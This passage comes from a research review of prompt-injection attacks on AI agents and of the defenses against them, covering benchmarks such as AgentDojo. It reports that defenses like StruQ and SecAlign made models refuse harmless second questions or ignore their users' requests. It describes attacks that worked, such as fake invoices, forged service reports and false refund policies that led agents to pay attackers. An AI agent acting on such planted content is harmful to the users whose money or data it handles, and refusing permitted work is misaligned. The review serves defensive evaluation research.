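| Protect AI detector | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

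DataFilter is a language model trained to delete injected instructions from tool results. ROPE tracks where sensitive arguments of a tool call came from and blocks the call if they came from untrusted content.

The static attack succeeded 0% of the time against PIGuard, but AutoDojo succeeded 28% of the time. PIGuard still has some value, since AutoDojo succeeded nearly twice as often without it. A developer who had seen only the static results would have no reason to expect the 28%, or to expect a gap between PIGuard and CaMeL, since both had the same static score.

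In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file that the attacker controls. The detector, PIGuard, removes most of the static attack, and the agent finds nothing to act on. The AutoDojo version looks like an ordinary invoice with the attacker as the payee, and PIGuard lets it through unchanged and the agent pays. The attacker's goal and the success check are the same in both versions, but the AutoDojo text no longer reads as a command.

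In some rows the adaptive attack did worse than the static one, mostly because Ma and colleagues did not let the loop return any of the attacks it started with, even if one of them was still the best. A real attacker would use whichever text worked better, so the higher of the two rates is the better estimate of the risk. The numbers also come from single runs, so the small differences mean little.

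A static test can also fail because its attacks rarely succeed even without a defense. On an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded in one of 389 cases (0.3%). This is a floor effect, like the one with the original attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna, and it makes good and useless defenses look alike. AutoDojo raised the undefended rate only to 1.8%, which is still too low to compare defenses. The table from Nasr and colleagues has a clearer example, where the static ASR on GPT-5 Mini is 0% in every row but the search ASR ranges from 47% to 81%.

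### How much the user's request leaves open

Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. A *fully specified* request states the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user provides. A *param-open* request states the action but not every detail, such as paying a bill from a file. An *action-open* request leaves even the action to outside content, such as carrying out Alice's to-do list.

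The AutoDojo ASR on GPT-4o-mini differed considerably between the three groups:

| Defense | Action-open (24 cases) | Param-open (238 cases) | Fully specified (127 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| DataFilter | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% |
| PIGuard | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| Protect AI detector | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Progent | 8.3% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| ROPE | 8.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% |

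Ma and colleagues' explanation is that an attacker doesn't need to write anything that looks like an instruction if the user has already told the agent to act on what it finds. A filter that looks for instructions then has little to detect.

The AgentDojo percentages are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The 24 action-open cases come from only four user tasks, three in Slack and one in banking. Most of the fully specified cases are in travel, where attacks generally succeed less often, and none are in Slack, so differences between applications could explain part of the gap. The banking tasks include all three kinds, with ASRs of 66.7%, 23.2% and 13.9% on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the first figure is based on only nine cases, six of which were successful attacks.

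Ma and colleagues repeated the test on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks and 114 action-open cases. They found the same pattern in two of its three applications, software development and shopping, but not in the third, an everyday assistant. In that application, the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini with no defense was above 66% for all three kinds of request. The agent took similar steps whatever the user had asked, so it encountered the planted text about equally often.

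Only 6% of these AgentDojo cases are action-open, so a defense can fail on most of the action-open cases with little effect on its overall ASR.

### Attacks on defenses that limit actions

Rewording an attack does little against Progent, ROPE or CaMeL, because their decisions depend mainly on what a tool call does or where its arguments came from. DRIFT was more vulnerable, and its ASR at least doubled under AutoDojo on most of the models tested. Ma and colleagues link this to DRIFT's detector-like component, which better wording can fool.

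The low rates for these defenses call for some caution. Ma and colleagues ran Progent and DRIFT with a cheaper auxiliary model during the search than in the final test, so the attacks were not fitted to the exact system they faced. Ma is also the lead author of ROPE.

The defenses can also be secure partly because the agent gets little done. With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL cut completion of ordinary tasks from 66.7% to 26.3%. Progent reduced completion only slightly on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it cut it from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE kept completion at 43.3% on AgentDyn, with an AutoDojo ASR of 2.9%.

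An attacker has to exploit the logic of the defense to get past limits on actions. In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined logs of successful static attacks and identified six reasons they worked: loose control over which tools the agent may use, loose control over tool arguments, leaks of untrusted text into a supposedly isolated model, errors by a model acting as judge, incomplete policies, and training that didn't carry over to tool results.

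IsolateGPT has one model write a plan and separate models carry it out. In one case, the user wanted to refund a friend, so the plan allowed the agent to read recent transactions and then send money. One transaction contained an injected instruction to send money to the attacker instead. The payment went through because the plan allowed sending money and nothing checked the recipient. A version of Progent with automatically written rules had a similar weakness. Its rules for paying a bill restricted which file the agent could read but not whom it could pay.

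CaMeL is designed to keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the task by writing a program. In a restaurant-booking task, the program failed to convert a restaurant's rating into a number because the field also contained the attacker's text. The error message quoted the field. When the planning model read the message to fix its program, it followed the injected instruction and added a hotel booking.

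Ji and colleagues then designed attacks around these weaknesses. Some rewrote the attacker's goal so that the agent could achieve it with tools that the user's task already required. Others gave different instructions to the agent and to the model checking it. The relative increases were large, but from tiny starting points:

| Defense | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | 0.48% | 1.91% |
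| CaMeL | 0.95% | 1.90% |
| Tool filter | 1.05% | 3.06% |
| LlamaFirewall | 0.84% | 3.37% |
| Task Shield | 2.07% | 5.37% |
| MELON | 0.95% | 4.53% |

These increases are at most a few dozen extra successes per defense. For the first four defenses, another language model judged whether the rewritten attacks had succeeded, so a few judging errors could matter. Ji and colleagues also switched off the parts of CaMeL that need manual configuration, whereas Ma and colleagues used CaMeL with its developers' policies. The weaknesses are real, but the table doesn't show how often a determined attacker could exploit them.

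Ji and colleagues got an attack success rate of 4.5% against MELON with hand-written attacks that they had not optimized, while Nasr and colleagues reached between 71% and 95%, depending on the model. Both groups call their attacks adaptive, though they differed in effort as well as in the models and cases they tested. Readers can therefore learn very little from the word "adaptive" about how hard the attackers tried.

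### Where the automated attacks did poorly

Hofer and colleagues provide the main evidence that automated attacks have limits. The attack that used a second language model to search for injections had an attack success rate of 45.2% on Qwen3-4B but only 4.7% on GPT-5, with no added defense on either model. The attack often failed on GPT-5 because the model asked the user for more details instead of acting on the injection.

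The 4.7% is an average over repeated runs, so it is not comparable with the rates from Nasr and colleagues, who counted a case as broken once the search found a text that worked. Hofer and colleagues also report the share of their 80 cases that were broken at least once in four independent attempts, which was 30% for GPT-5. This figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

They also tested whether an attacker could prepare an attack on a small open model and use it on other models. They took strings that a gradient-guided search had optimized on Qwen3-4B and kept only those that had worked on that model. The attack success rate was between 22% and 36% on larger Qwen models, below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker apparently needs access to the target or a closely related model. But the test covered only one source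 model and one type of attack, strings that look mostly like random text. Attacks in ordinary language might transfer better.

A low ASR may also reflect a weak attacker. When GPT-5 Mini wrote the injections, texts meant to work across many tasks had an ASR of 0.4% against GPT-5, compared with 4.7% when GPT-5 wrote them. Some attacking models also refused to write injections or wrote ones that warned the target, so an evaluator could easily mistake the attacker's safety training for robustness in the target. These problems initially affected about 47% of GPT-5 Mini's final outputs, and better prompting reduced this to about 23%.

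Qwen3-4B often followed injections made to look authoritative, such as a fake system alert. GPT-5 mostly ignored these. The injections that worked on it looked like expected document content, or like a step it had to complete before doing the user's task. AutoDojo's fake invoice is of the same type.

Newer results suggest that stronger models are still vulnerable to a better-trained attacker. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes attackers trained by reinforcement learning against a series of increasingly resistant models. The attackers practiced only on software development tasks from AgentDyn, but on AgentDojo they succeeded in all four applications against both GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. A static attack and the untrained attacking model never succeeded there, so tests using only those two could easily have made the models seem immune.

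### Is the attacker unrealistically strong?

One objection is that few real attackers have 800 queries per case, a detector's internal scores, or a language model trained for the job. Ji and colleagues defend testing with templates on these grounds. They argue that templates are the most practical attack because real attackers usually have little computing power and know little about the system. Ma and colleagues similarly object that the work of Nasr and colleagues shows only that defenses can be broken in principle.

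Nasr and colleagues reply with Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 work on military cryptography, that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A test should therefore measure how well a defense holds up against an attacker who understands it. They add that a defense that a rented cluster of processors can break in a day is not secure in the way encryption is, because breaking encryption would take more computation than anyone has.

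Kerckhoffs's principle is a good answer to the objection that attackers wouldn't know the defense. Designs leak, and several of these defenses are public. Anyone can download Prompt Guard, for example, and see how it scores a text. But the principle only covers knowledge of the design. The assumptions that an attacker gets hundreds of attempts, or sees the agent's reasoning after each one, need their own justification, and whether they hold depends on the product. An attacker can open an account on a public assistant and practice in private, but attacking a company's internal agent may require sending real emails, and the failed ones could reveal the attack.

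For many defenses, the dispute matters little in practice because weaker attackers also succeed. The median number of queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro was below 50 for every defense in the first table. The search beat MELON in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B without any knowledge of the defense. AutoDojo got past PIGuard in 28% of cases after six rounds, knowing only which attempts had succeeded. More rounds helped only a little, raising the ASR from 26.0% after two to 30.8% after twelve. Giving the attacking model PIGuard's scores and the reason each attempt had failed lowered the ASR to 23.4%, because its texts became more focused on passing the filter but less effective at steering the agent.

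In other cases the attacker's resources matter a great deal. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo had a 4.6% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the search by Nasr and colleagues reached 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models differ, but AutoDojo also had far fewer attempts and had to find one text that works for many unknown requests, while the other search could fit its text to a single known request. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trains an attacker by reinforcement learning and falls between the two in resources, with 260 evaluations for each pair of user task and attacker goal.

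Static tests are useful alongside adaptive ones because a static ASR can indicate how well a defense handles crude attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can be useful for stopping such attacks. But developers seldom say that a near-zero ASR applies only to crude attackers. Ji and colleagues defend templates as realistic, but later in the same paper they conclude that static results probably overestimate robustness.

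### The goals stay the same

All of these studies took their attackers' goals from existing benchmarks. The search can change the wording, the disguise and sometimes the tools, but a success check written in advance determines the score. If no check exists for an inflated refund, causing one doesn't raise the score, so nothing steers the search toward it. Even a perfect search would therefore close only the effort gap, and would not measure how well a defense handles goals the benchmark leaves out.

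This especially limits what the studies can establish about system-level defenses. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar defenses because the attacker's goal in most of the chosen scenarios requires an action outside a plan fixed in advance, so the attacks were bound to fail. They suggest testing such defenses on tasks where the agent's next step must depend on what it reads. AutoDojo included these defenses, but with the same goals and only four action-open tasks from AgentDojo. The good results for CaMeL, Progent and ROPE are therefore evidence that these defenses stop unauthorized actions under a stronger attack. The tests hardly covered attackers who want the agent to take an authorized action for a false reason or give the user a wrong answer.

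## Attacks that corrupt the user's task instead of replacing it

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark for task tampering, in which the attacker tries to make the agent do the user's task with the wrong amount, recipient, access level or message. Chang and colleagues would class most of these attacks as related to the task and aimed only at arguments or output.

### Authority instead of wording

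Zhang and colleagues define prompt injection as planted content that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to determine, whether or not the content reads as an instruction. Many researchers instead define it as an instruction hidden in data, which wrongly includes Alice's to-do list and leaves out the false refund policy.

In their refund example, an online marketplace asks its agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and names the order record as the basis for the refund. The record authorizes $899.99. The buyer, who can write only in the dispute evidence, claims $1,074.99. Since the buyer has no authority over the amount, the claim is an attack even if phrased as a statement of fact.

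Now suppose the marketplace asks only what reason the buyer gave for wanting a refund. If the buyer lies about the damage, the agent will pass on a falsehood, but one from the source the user chose for this question. Zhang and colleagues call this misinformation and note that detecting it usually takes independent evidence. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *PIArena* that injection can reduce to disinformation when the attacker's task aligns with the user's, and that many defenses then stop working. The authority test can still separate the two if someone has specified which source has authority over each question.

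Zhang and colleagues required every case to meet three conditions, concerning authority, control and harm. The user's request had to settle the decision itself or name a record or procedure that settles it. The attacker had to control something the agent reads during the task, and accepting the planted text had to cause a harm specified in advance. Two annotators checked 111 draft cases. They agreed on 92.8% for control and 98.2% for harm, but on only 84.7% for authority. The central condition was therefore the hardest to apply, even for people who could see the whole case. After revisions and rejections, 90 cases remained.

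This requirement probably makes the test easier for agents than ordinary work, because real users seldom state which record should take priority. Zhang and colleagues accept that context can establish which record is authoritative without the user saying so. They left such cases out because an agent may be unable to verify the context when it has to decide.

### Six arguments for the same harm

The cases come from three simulated workplaces: a company's office assistant (28), a bot that maintains a software repository (31) and the marketplace (31). Within each case, Zhang and colleagues kept the task, the attacker, the location of the planted text and the harm the same, and varied only how the text justified the harmful outcome.

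They derived six kinds of justification from a standard mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty. In that model, an agent's choice depends on its goal, its rule for choosing, and its beliefs about the available actions, their consequences, the meaning of what it observes and the current state of the world. An attacker can target any of these:

| Target | How the buyer could argue for $1,074.99 |
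|---|---|
| Objective | Ask for a refund of that amount |
| Decision rule | Invent a policy that adds the $175 repair cost to refunds |
| Expected consequences | Warn that a smaller refund will trigger a chargeback |
| Available actions | Claim that the system can't process a smaller refund |
| Reading of observations | Claim that the $899.99 on display leaves out a repair allowance |
| Current state | Assert that the authorized total is $1,074.99 |

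Each case has up to three separately written attacks per target, plus one attack that combines several arguments. There are 1,343 single-target attacks in total. Running every attack on five models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5), without a defense and with each of seven defenses, produced 57,320 attacked runs.

Of the six kinds of attack, those on the objective are the most similar to the instruction overrides in other benchmarks. All six are meant to cause the same harm, so an easier goal can't explain a difference in success.

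In one marketplace case, a seller advertised a $2,799.99 camera as shooting 20 frames per second, but the buyer measured 8.2. The platform's policy treats such measurements as objective evidence whatever the parties call them, so the agent should approve the refund. Planted text that simply told the agent to deny the refund worked on none of the five models. A false claim that the buyer had measured the wrong shutter mode worked on two, and an invented report from the manufacturer's service center worked on three. The report was presented as a response to the dispute but was dated two days before the buyer opened the dispute.

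This case also shows that injection can be hard to distinguish from misinformation. A genuine service report would be relevant to the dispute, and a careful human might want to verify it before applying the policy. One could reasonably call the seller's text forged evidence instead of an injection.

### What the defenses stopped

These results are averages over the five models. The overall ASR includes all attacks, and each of the next three columns covers only single-target attacks of one kind.

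| Defense | Overall ASR | Objective | Observations | State | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 12.7% | 11.5% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 6.3% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT's isolator alone | 6.6% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| Full DRIFT | 7.0% | 2.5% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 88.9% |
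| Progent | 15.4% | 12.4% | 13.2% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 8.1% | 7.6% | 12.3% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent's 15.4% is so close to the undefended 17.0% that the difference could be chance. Its rules have to allow the refund tool because the task needs it, and they can't fix the amount in advance because the agent learns it only during the task. Zhang and colleagues examined the logs for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that Progent had blocked 8 of 116 harmful calls, all through its checks on arguments rather than its list of permitted tools.

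Progent seemed to help in the office setting, where the attack success rate fell from 14.8% to 6.4%. But the agent completed only 43.6% of the ordinary tasks there, so many attacks may have failed just because the agent got stuck.

DRIFT's plan and argument checklist added little protection for the same reason. Adding them to its isolator, the component that removes suspicious text from tool results, did not lower the ASR and lowered utility by about nine percentage points. The isolator provided nearly all the protection. On GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed 78% to 85% of the objective attacks but only 26% to 34% of those on observations or state. When an attack on observations or state got through, the agents followed it about as often as they did without a defense.

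This gap is the strongest result in the study. With the isolator, state attacks succeeded 9.7 percentage points more often than objective attacks (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 14.0), and they succeeded more often in all three settings.

The pattern without a defense is less clear. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that attacks on decision rules, available actions and state succeeded more often on average than objective attacks, but only the difference for decision rules is clearly larger than chance. In the office setting, objective attacks succeeded more often than state attacks (19.2% vs. 10.7%). The pattern is unclear partly because not every case supports all six kinds of attack. Among the 37 cases that do, objective attacks had the lowest success rate (9.4%) and state attacks the highest (21.8%).

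The models themselves also seem more suspicious of commands than of false facts. When openly rejecting an objective attack, Sonnet 4.5 identified the text as manipulation 69% of the time, and GLM-5 did so 38% of the time. Both models did this least often for attacks on state or observations.

To test whether wording alone explained the gap in detection, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the attacks to evade a separate detector, which saw only the item containing the planted text. This detector flagged 98.9% of objective attacks and 66.3% of state attacks before the rewriting, and 74.3% and 31.9% afterwards, so the gap remained. However, the rewritten state attacks succeeded slightly less often against DRIFT's isolator, at 9.8% instead of 12.2%. AutoDojo's attacks likewise became less effective when fitted more closely to PIGuard.

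Repeating the user's request after every tool result reduced the ASR to 10.4% without reducing utility. This may be partly due to the benchmark's design. In these cases, the request determines the right decision or names what determines it, so repeating it reminds the agent of the right answer. Another defense, a system prompt that ranks the sources in each workplace by trust, lowered the ASR to 8.9% with 99.3% utility, but Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern, warning that the prompt states the principles they used to construct the cases.

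CaMeL had the lowest ASR for every kind of attack. In this setup, it accepted consequential values such as amounts and recipients only from fields that Zhang and colleagues had marked as trusted. But it also completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, and an agent that doesn't issue a refund can't issue an inflated one. If successful attacks had fallen only in proportion to completed tasks, the ASR would have dropped from 17.0% to about 2.4%. It actually dropped to 1.3%. This crude comparison suggests that unfinished work could explain most of the drop.

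### Limits of the results

Zhang and colleagues modified all the runtime defenses to work with their own agent, so a poor result may reflect those changes rather than the original defense. They ran each attack only once per configuration. None of the attackers adapted to the defense they faced, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

In another respect, the rates overstate everyday risk. The attacker doesn't know the user's exact task, but Zhang and colleagues paired each attack with a task that reaches the targeted decision. Outside a benchmark, agents would never read much of the planted text during such a task. The ASR therefore measures how often an attack works once the agent faces the relevant decision.

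The language-model tool Claude Code drafted the cases and attacks, and two of the five tested agents were Claude models. Zhang and colleagues can't rule out that this influenced the results, but the results show no obvious bias in one direction, since Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate without defenses and Sonnet 4 the second highest. Human reviewers agreed with 96.4% of the sampled target labels and 97.2% of the sampled scores.

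An ASR of 17.0% is also well below the rates of 90% and more that Nasr and colleagues reached, but they counted a case as broken once a search found one text that worked. Counted in a similar way, the average model here fell for at least one single-target attack in 51 of the 90 cases without a defense, and in 32 with DRIFT's isolator. The other five targets together have more attacks per case than the objective does, which gives them more chances to break a case. With three attacks per case from each group, objective attacks broke 5.5% of cases behind the isolator, and attacks on the other targets broke 16.7%.

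### Plain instructions with goals close to the task

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tests different arguments for the same harm. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, use plain instructions for every attack and vary the harm instead. Some of their attacks ask for a result very close to the correct one. In an AgentDojo banking task, the user wants to set up a recurring payment. The ordinary attack asks the agent to change the user's password, while the closer attack asks it to start the payment a day late.

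They tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are newer than any that Zhang and colleagues used. With three attempts per case on AgentDojo, the ASR ranged across models from 1.5% to 5.9% for the ordinary goals and from 7.5% to 32.4% for the nearly correct results.

The two sets of rates aren't fully comparable because a matching tool call counted as a success for the closer goals, while the ordinary goals had to pass AgentDojo's own check of the final state. But the gap remained when Gong and colleagues also ran tasks without tools, where a language model judged both kinds of attack. On those tasks, Meta SecAlign had an ASR of 3.2% for ordinary goals and 36.7% for nearly correct answers.

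A payment that starts a day late may be worthless to an attacker, and Gong and colleagues don't claim that this approach would help an attacker with a particular objective. In a separate test, the goals closer to the user's task had to be harmful, but the agent could still complete that task correctly. These goals had an ASR of only 2.8% to 12.8% on AgentDojo, but this was higher than the ASR for ordinary goals on every model. Resistance to unrelated commands therefore doesn't fully carry over to commands that fit the task, even when the attacker doesn't try to disguise them.

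### ARGUS and context-aware attacks

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng et al., 2026) studied attacks written to fit the surrounding material. For example, a user asks the agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and the attacker adds a note to the bill asking for the same amount to be sent to another account as a service charge. A defense that permits only the tools the task needs will let the second payment through, because both payments use the same tool.

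ARGUS tries to determine whether trustworthy evidence supports each action. It keeps a graph of everything the agent has read and done, and labels each passage as benign or anomalous. A passage counts as anomalous if it conflicts with the task or makes a claim that nothing earlier supports, such as a reference to a compliance policy the agent never looked up. Before any action that changes something, ARGUS traces the action's arguments back to the passages they came from. If any are anomalous, it checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the action. It also compares every such action with three limits derived from the user's request. When a check fails, it blocks the action and gives the agent a hint about what to verify.

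Weng and colleagues tested the defense on AgentLure, their own benchmark, which combines 40 tasks with eight kinds of attack. The defense reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, while utility fell only from 92.5% to 87.5%. MELON had a lower attack success rate, 1.6%, but completed 65% of ordinary tasks. All these results are for one small model, GPT-4o-mini.

The people who wrote the attacks then rewrote them with full knowledge of ARGUS and its logs, which raised the attack success rate to 5.9%. This is a much weaker test than an automated search with hundreds of attempts, because they settled on one rewritten version of each attack before the final run. Even so, attacks through messages between agents succeeded six times in 40, up from one.

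ARGUS did much worse in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where it reduced the ASR from 17.0% to 9.8% and utility from 95.3% to 78.9%. The models and the implementation differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. But ARGUS also has to recognize which passages are anomalous, which is probably a weak point because a false statement that reads like an ordinary record is harder to spot than an unexplained service charge. When Weng and colleagues removed this recognition step, the ASR on AgentLure rose to 25.0%, almost as high as with no defense.

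Correct reasoning from the available evidence can't stop an attack if that evidence is false. In one of the rewritten attacks, a forged invoice was the only source for the account number, and ARGUS allowed the payment. Weng and colleagues suggest signing records and checking who issued a document.

### Checking who may set each value

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a defense should accept each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. In the refund case, the amount could come from the order record but not from the buyer's evidence, so the defense wouldn't have to decide whether the buyer's text looks suspicious.

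*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why this check has to apply to individual arguments rather than whole tool calls. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to the boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. Blocking every call influenced by the page would stop the agent from sending the summary, while allowing such calls would let the page change the recipient.

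Their system, PACT, gives every argument a role, such as destination, command, password or content, and records where each value came from. When the agent combines values, the result keeps all their sources and the lowest of their trust levels. A web page can then supply content but not a destination. On AgentDojo, with the three strongest models, PACT stopped every attack. Its utility was 38.1% to 46.4%, which is 8 to 16 percentage points above CaMeL but still low. Part of the difficulty is assigning the labels automatically. On 20 real tools, PACT identified an argument's role correctly 87.1% of the time and a value's origin 77.4% of the time.

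*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, a system that sets such rules separately for each task. A planning model, given only the user's request and the list of tools, specifies where each important value may come from. If the user wants to book a flight, the flight code must come from the flight search, so a code planted in a hotel listing fails the check. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph reduced the ASR from 40% to 1%, while utility fell only from 79% to 76%. Without the check on where values came from, the ASR was 18%.

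These results are promising, but Zhang and colleagues tested neither system, and most of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent take an action separate from the user's task. AuthGraph would also accept a false flight code if the attacker had tampered with the flight search itself.

Such checks would still have difficulty with tampering that puts the harm in text the agent writes, such as an email or a note explaining a decision, as happens in 38 of the 90 cases. This text often needs to include outside information, and Fan and colleagues state that PACT doesn't protect against harmful text in a permitted content field.

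The camera dispute shows the other difficulty. The agent denies the refund by choosing one of the tool's fixed options. The seller's evidence influences which option it chooses, but the agent doesn't have to copy the value from that evidence. Tracing where the value came from may therefore reveal nothing wrong, and the defense would have to judge whether the agent had legitimate reasons for choosing it.

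## What defenses learn from benchmark attacks

Some detectors catch planted commands but miss planted falsehoods. This may be partly because most public collections of attacks available to their developers consist of commands. A defense is fitted to a benchmark if it depends on features that the benchmark's attacks share but other attacks may lack. Its attack success rate (ASR) on that benchmark then overstates the protection it gives, even if nobody intended this.

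### How a defense becomes fitted

Developers can train a model on attack texts similar to those in the test. They can also adjust a prompt, a threshold or a set of rules until the test score improves. Research groups can abandon designs that score badly, so the published designs are those that happen to suit the test. Experiments provide direct evidence that training fits defenses to the test. For tuning and selective publication, the evidence shows only that the effect could be large.

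In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets of attacks and harmless texts to train simple classifiers that detect attacks from a language model's internal activations. Fomin measured their AUC, the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless text. In the usual test, which uses new texts from the training datasets, the AUC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on a dataset left out of training entirely. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

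Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts, so a classifier that recognizes the source of a text can often infer its label. A separate classifier identified the source with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin found that 28% of the most influential features in one model, and 44% in another, lost most of their predictive weight when a particular dataset was missing. But deleting those features from the first model hardly changed its AUC, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap.

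The same study shows how much tuning could matter. Fomin had Llama-3.1-8B judge whether texts were attacks, using four prompts. Depending on the prompt, the model caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections. The prompt that caught 93% also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA. A developer who chose a prompt on a test without such emails could pick that prompt and report an excellent result. This doesn't show that any published defense was developed this way.

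Selective publication is harder to observe because abandoned designs leave little trace. Suppose 20 groups each build a defense that would let through 10% of attacks in the long run, and each group tests its defense on 80 cases. If the results are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one defense lets through three or fewer attacks, for an ASR below 4%. Testing on a fresh set of similar cases would expose that kind of luck, but not a design that works on cases like the benchmark's and fails on others.

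### When a surface feature replaces intent

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, offer an explanation of what goes wrong in training. Each training text $x$ has a label $z$, either attack or harmless. A surface feature $\phi(x)$ could be the text's position in the prompt, a particular word or the topic. They expect a model to learn a shortcut when

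$$I(\phi(x); z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x); z)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the surface feature is much more informative about the label than the intent is, the model can do well in training by using only the feature.

This condition can't strictly hold in a correctly labeled dataset, because intent determines the label completely and no feature can predict it better. But a weaker condition is enough. If every injection in the training data comes last, position predicts the label as well as intent does and is much easier to learn. Li, Yu and colleagues similarly say that training favors cues that are easy to detect. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to answer the right instruction rather than output a label, but the model can still learn the same shortcut by ignoring whatever instruction comes last.

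### Three tests on harmless inputs

To find such shortcuts, Li, Yu and colleagues used inputs that contain no attack at all. For the position test, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked for both answers. These are the refusal rates on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects:

| Model | Defense | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
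| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

"Refused" here means the response contained no recognizable answer, which includes cases where the model stopped after the first question. Without a defense, neither model exceeded 4%.

The 90% for Llama-3 looks worse than it is because its prompt put the second question in the slot for untrusted data. StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in that slot, so the model arguably behaved as trained. Mistral received both questions in the same instruction and still left most of the second questions unanswered, which is better evidence of a position shortcut.

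The undefended models also seem to have received the questions one at a time, which makes the comparison uneven. In a fairer follow-up with five questions per prompt, undefended Mistral kept answering throughout, while the version with StruQ answered far less often from the second question on.

For the trigger-word test, Li, Yu and colleagues took 113 harmless prompts that each contain three words common in attacks. They ran five detectors on these prompts, then removed the words and ran the detectors again:

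| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li, Yu and colleagues emphasize the comparison with ordinary harmless prompts, of which Lakera Guard flagged only 9.1%. This suggests that trigger words raise the flagging rate by 49 percentage points, but the two sets contain different prompts. Removing the trigger words from the prompts that contain them lowers the rate by only about 11 points. Trigger words clearly matter for Protect AI's detector, while Deepset's detector flags nearly everything in this set with or without them.

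When the fine-tuned models had to classify the same prompts, Llama-3 with SecAlign flagged 15.9% of those containing trigger words, up from 7.1% without a defense. Mistral with SecAlign flagged none.

The test of unfamiliar topics is the weakest of the three. Average accuracy on MMLU and two sets of science and mathematics problems fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama-3 with StruQ, and to 22.4% with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and 10.1% with SecAlign. Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that the defenses fail to generalize beyond the topics in their training data. But they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the training could have damaged the models' reasoning on every topic. Three of the four averages for defended models match those from the two-question prompts, so the position effect may account for much of the drop.

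### The same shortcut in a working agent

SecAlign's developers later ran into the position shortcut. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) points out that SecAlign's training always put the injection at the end of the data. But when an AgentDojo run begins, the last instruction in the prompt is the user's request. In one case, a model trained this way returned an empty reply when the user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment.

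Llama-3.3-70B completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks before the training and 15.5% after it. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 0%, but that means little for an agent that ignores its user. When Chen and colleagues placed about half of the injections at the start of the data, utility rose to 84.5%, with an ASR of 1.9%. They changed nothing else between the versions, which is direct evidence that the arrangement of the training attacks caused the failure.

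The old example answers in SecAlign's dataset were also a problem. Utility was again 15.5% when positions were randomized but those answers were kept. The repaired model, Meta SecAlign, uses answers that the original model wrote. It was still vulnerable to the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues.

### Why blanket distrust scores well

Wang and colleagues, who built AgentPI, objected that existing benchmarks let a defense ignore what the agent reads with little loss of utility. If a defense deletes every instruction from tool results, and the agent needs such an instruction to complete a share $q$ of the tasks, utility is at most $1-q$. A benchmark with $q=0$ therefore can't penalize a defense for deleting every instruction. On such a benchmark, a defense that tries to tell good instructions from bad ones can at best match the one that deletes them all, and any mistake lowers its score.

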